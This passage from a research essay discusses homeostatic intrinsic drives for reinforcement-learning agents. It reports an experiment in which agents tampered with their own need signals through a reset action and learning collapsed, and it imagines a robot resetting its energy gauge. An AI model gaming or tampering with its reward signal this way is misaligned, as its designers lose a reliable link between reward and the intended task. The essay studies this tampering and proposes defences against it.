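Because this number was positive, Metoyer had predicted in a publicly dated plan that learning would collapse, and it did. The average success rate in DoorKey fell from 0.83 to 0.14, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. The drive had previously helped agents learn, but agents with it now did worse than those with only the task reward, which averaged 0.29, although that comparison used different random starting values.

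This test involved one drive, one task and a reset that carried no penalty. It shows that a drive can do well in a search and in a new task without being resistant to tampering.

### What a drive loses when it moves into a machine

Part of the difficulty is that a machine may have no body to create the need. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* treats a "vulnerable" body as an assumption of homeostatic reinforcement learning. Hamidi and Deacon go further, arguing that an agent whose reward comes from an engineer has the engineer's goals rather than its own. In their view, homeostatic theories leave the origin of the set points to evolution, and a full theory of agents would need a body that has to keep itself going.

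Metoyer's agents lost only the task reward if they left a door closed. When an agent reset its need to open doors, this satisfied the need as fully as opening one would have. An animal's hunger, however, tracks a real shortage, and an animal that stops eating will starve.

A robot could have real needs. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests regulating energy, motor strain and heat, each within a preferred range, with a setting for how much weight they get relative to the robot's task. A program in a data centre has less to regulate, since people manage its power and cooling.

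A real need for energy does not prevent a robot from tampering with its energy gauge. Suppose that a robot has 6 units of energy, uses one per step, and can set its own gauge to 10. Doing so reduces its drive to zero, but the robot still stops after six steps. Stopping is a penalty for tampering, much like the one that restored learning in Metoyer's experiment, but it comes too late for the robot to learn from it. An outer loop could still select against robots that tamper, as evolution selects against animals that ignore hunger, but only if losing power lowers their fitness.

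A drive also has to suit the agent's sensors, actions and learning rules. Hand-designed needs helped agents in DoorKey, but when the needs grew too quickly, agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. Normalisation determined whether this happened. The same needs were nearly useless in UnlockPickup with general detectors, but were the best reward in KeyCorridor with detectors made for keys and locked doors. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the detectors may not fully explain the contrast.

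In animals, evolution has adjusted the hunger drive, the taste for sugar and the signals from the gut together. A designer who copied only the drive and the taste would leave out the gut signals, which correct an animal's first impression of a food. To copy their role as well, the designer would have to find a second signal that the machine could not fake as easily as the one standing in for taste.

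Finally, selection cannot protect a drive against an exploit that never occurred during selection. The CMA-ES search never exposed its winner's vulnerability to the reset action, so it could not reject the winner on that basis. Evolution has the same limitation. The mice studied by Betley and colleagues learned to like flavours that accompanied the silencing of their hunger neurons. Wild mice cannot switch these neurons off directly, so there has been no selection against this learning.

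Metoyer recommends that designers search for drives in worlds that include the exploits they can foresee, such as a reset action. Metoyer also recommends tasks with different structures, such as several doors or distracting objects, so that the search does not settle on a drive that suits only one sequence of steps. Metoyer did not run this search. Such a search might find drives for which a reset earns nothing, but in this design that would mean giving some needs negative weights or leaving out the drive, and either could remove much of the drive's benefit to a learner.
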